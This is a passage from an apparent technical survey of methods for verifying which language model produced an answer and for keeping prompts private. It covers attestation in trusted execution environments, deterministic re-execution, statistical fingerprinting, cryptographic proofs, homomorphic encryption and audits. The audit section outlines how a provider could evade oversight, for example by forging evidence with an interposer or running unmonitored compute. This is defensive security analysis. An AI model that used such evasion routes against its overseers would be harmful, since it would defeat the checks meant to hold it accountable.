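
1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one honest operator is enough to reveal a wrong answer, all five have to collude to hide it. The chance of that is

0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0000000032

or about 3 in a billion. Revealing a disagreement is easier than settling it, though. A client who accepts the majority's answer can be fooled by any three of the five, and the chance of at least three failures is about 8 in 100,000.

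These figures assume that the operators fail independently. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a flaw in a shared vendor's product that lets one attacker control all five:

| What goes wrong | Independent operators | With a 1% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operator can expose the prompt | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| At least three can outvote the rest | 0.008% | 1.0% |
| All five can hide a wrong answer | 0.0000003% | 1.0% |

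The shared flaw hardly changes the risk to the prompt, but it raises the risk of a hidden wrong answer by a factor of about three million, because almost all of that risk now comes from the vendor. Adding more operators with the same hardware, even dozens, would barely reduce it.

The 2% and 1% figures are invented, but shared weaknesses are common in practice. If a client accepts quotes from any Intel machine, an attacker with a single stolen key could impersonate all five operators. Choosing some operators with AMD processors would protect against a flaw in one company's firmware, but researchers have attacked both companies' chips through the memory bus. The operators would probably all use NVIDIA GPUs and perhaps the same open-source serving program.

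### Checking answers by running the model again

The most direct check on an answer is to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the results. This is hard because GPUs round their results, and the order of calculations changes the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

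A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on how many other requests it is processing. The order usually changes the result only slightly, but if two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may differ too. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input matched exactly.

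One remedy is to fix the order. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose runs are bit-for-bit identical, so comparing them can settle a dispute over an answer. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a fixed order gives up some of the parallelism that makes GPUs fast and requires new GPU code. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, avoids most of these drawbacks by recording how the server did the calculation and then reproducing the rounding. This works if the software avoids certain operations whose order nobody controls, and the checker can emulate one type of NVIDIA GPU on another. The rounding errors then serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced the answer.

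Other methods tolerate small differences. In *TOPLOC*, the provider stores hashes of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that needs no cooperation from the provider. The tester sends prompts with randomness turned off, so the model always picks its most likely next token, and compares the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

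Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that re-running a request requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. The full prompt may include hidden instructions from the provider. This objection is strong for closed models, but anyone with a suitable GPU can do the check for open-weight models, which are most of what the small attested services sell.

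### Looking for a substituted model from outside

Customers can also test a closed service, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes doing so by asking trivial questions many times and using the distribution of one-word answers as a fingerprint of the model. The paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues, which tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Some of those providers may have compressed the model to save money rather than replaced it, but their customers still didn't get the model as published.

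*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far an answer's underlying probabilities are from those of an ideal, full-precision run. Ordinary rounding produces small errors with a predictable distribution, while a different or heavily compressed model produces larger ones.

Statistical tests work best against a provider that cheats often. If a provider substitutes 5% of its answers and each check reliably detects a substitution, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it substitutes 1%, the tester needs 299 checks for the same chance. These tests can show which model a service usually runs, but not which model produced a particular answer. A provider that recognises the test questions can also send them to the right model, so the tests need to look like ordinary traffic.

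### Cryptographic proofs and their current cost

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a specific model, identified by a commitment to its weights, produced a specific answer. The proof relies on mathematics rather than a device key, so it is still good evidence after any failure in the table. It doesn't protect the prompt, because the provider has to read it to run the model. "Zero knowledge" here usually means that the client learns nothing about the provider's weights.

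These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model over four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. That is about 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's own serving software, or about 90 times as long as on a faster standard system. Gloria Z's June 2026 estimate of several orders of magnitude is therefore out of date for the best systems.

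Solberg's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version's most likely next word matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Each proof of 4,096 tokens is about 135 MiB and takes a processor 19 seconds to check. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends them for auditors of open-weight models.

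Anthropic's FlashProve, announced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), hides the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a Llama model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token, and that each proof is about 19 MB. By default, a proof covers only one token of the answer. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

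Checking only a random part of the calculation should take less computation, but how much less varies. In *Seal, Then Sample*, proving a sample of one Llama-2-70B run took 21 minutes, after the system had spent 13.5 hours producing a whole-number record of the run. Song's design lets the provider use its normal serving software, but with the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

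### Keeping prompts secret without a TEE

Homomorphic encryption protects the prompt even if every chip vendor is dishonest, because the server never decrypts it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and in 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only reading the prompt, not generating an answer. THEMIS, an open-source system from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), also ran all 32 layers of the same model on a single H100.

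The overhead is still far higher than for cryptographic proofs. On an RTX PRO 6000 GPU, processing the encrypted 128-token prompt takes 85.3 seconds. Solberg reports that ordinary software on the same type of GPU processes 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in 0.46 seconds. After adjustment for prompt length and model size, processing the encrypted prompt is roughly 20,000 times slower. The true ratio for short prompts is probably lower, because they don't keep an ordinary server fully busy. Encryption doesn't guarantee correctness either, since the server could still run a smaller model on the encrypted prompt.

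Multi-party computation splits the prompt among several servers so that no single server can read it. If all five operators in the earlier example had to combine their pieces to recover it, the chance of exposure would fall from 9.6% to about 3 in a billion, again assuming independence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that the extra delay and traffic make it harder to spread the servers around the world.

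*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses a system that hides prompts to check answers as well. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, the check is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method it was compared with. If that method was about as slow as zkLLM, checking one pass would take around 26 seconds, and a model needs a pass for every token it generates. The check also gives weaker guarantees than a zero-knowledge proof.

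The easiest protection is to send less data. A client can remove names and account numbers, leave out documents that the question doesn't need, or run a smaller model on its own computer for the most sensitive work. This limits the damage from every failure in the table and from those nobody has discovered yet. It works less well when the question itself is sensitive, as with a rare illness or an unannounced merger, because the model may need the details that identify the person or company.

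### Private chat

Someone who asks a chatbot about their health mainly needs confidentiality. None of the methods for checking answers can detect that somebody has read the question, and homomorphic encryption is too slow for conversation. Attestation is the only technical protection that is currently fast enough, apart from using a local model or sending less information.

The calculation with five operators suggests that this person should use one carefully chosen service rather than spread the same conversation over several. The best choice is probably a service that runs on servers owned by a separate company with good physical security, and whose measured code erases session keys and stores no chats. An attacker would then need help from the data centre to carry out a memory attack, but flawed code would still be a risk.

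It also helps if the operator can't choose which user's prompts go to which machine. Gloria Z calls this non-targetability, and suggests relays that hide users' identities, and a public log of software releases so that nobody can secretly give one user a different version. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised and requests go to machines at random, an attacker sees about 0.1% of the traffic and can't pick a victim. A person who sends 1,000 separate prompts would still, on average, send about one to that machine.

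### Proof for an auditor or regulator

A regulator may want proof that a company used the model it had declared, for example the version that passed a safety test. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system for this on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100:

1. Somebody requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, a safety evaluation or a chat session, and supplies a nonce.
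2. The confidential VM hashes the model and the other inputs, runs the operation on the GPU and hashes the outputs.
3. The VM combines these hashes with the GPU's attestation evidence and puts the result in REPORTDATA.
4. The company gives the resulting quote to the regulator, who compares the hashes with values from a trusted authority.

The regulator doesn't need to see the weights or the data, and common operations take less than 11% longer. The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks.

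Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels. This omission is serious in an audit because the company under audit may own the servers and has a reason to deceive the regulator. It could use an interposer to forge the evidence. The regulator also receives the quotes afterwards and may not have chosen the nonces, so a later key leak would make the whole archive doubtful unless somebody had already timestamped it.

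A genuine quote can also be true but misleading. Gloria Z warns that if the software hashes the weights before compressing them, the hash may not identify the model that ran. The operator could also start a second, unmonitored confidential VM alongside the one it shows the auditor. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, an unreported 1% would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Quotes would not reveal this unreported computation, though power and network meters might.

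Auditors have options that chat users lack. They can inspect the servers, demand access to the weights and re-run requests. In one workable procedure, the company records a timestamped commitment to every prompt, answer, model version and random seed. The auditor then picks some at random and checks them by re-execution or with a cryptographic proof. The company commits before it knows which answers the auditor will pick, so it can't prepare only those. Gloria Z suggests re-running the requests inside another confidential VM, so the auditor doesn't have to see the prompts or the weights.

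Proving an answer costs 50 to 90 times as much as generating it, so proving one answer in 1,000 would add 5 to 9% to the company's computing bill. This is similar to the upper limit that Chantasantitam and colleagues report for attesting every operation, but the proofs would still be valid if Intel's keys had leaked. For an open-weight model, the auditor can re-run the sample for much less. For a closed model whose owner won't share the weights, a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve is more suitable, though with its default setting the auditor would learn about only one token per proof.
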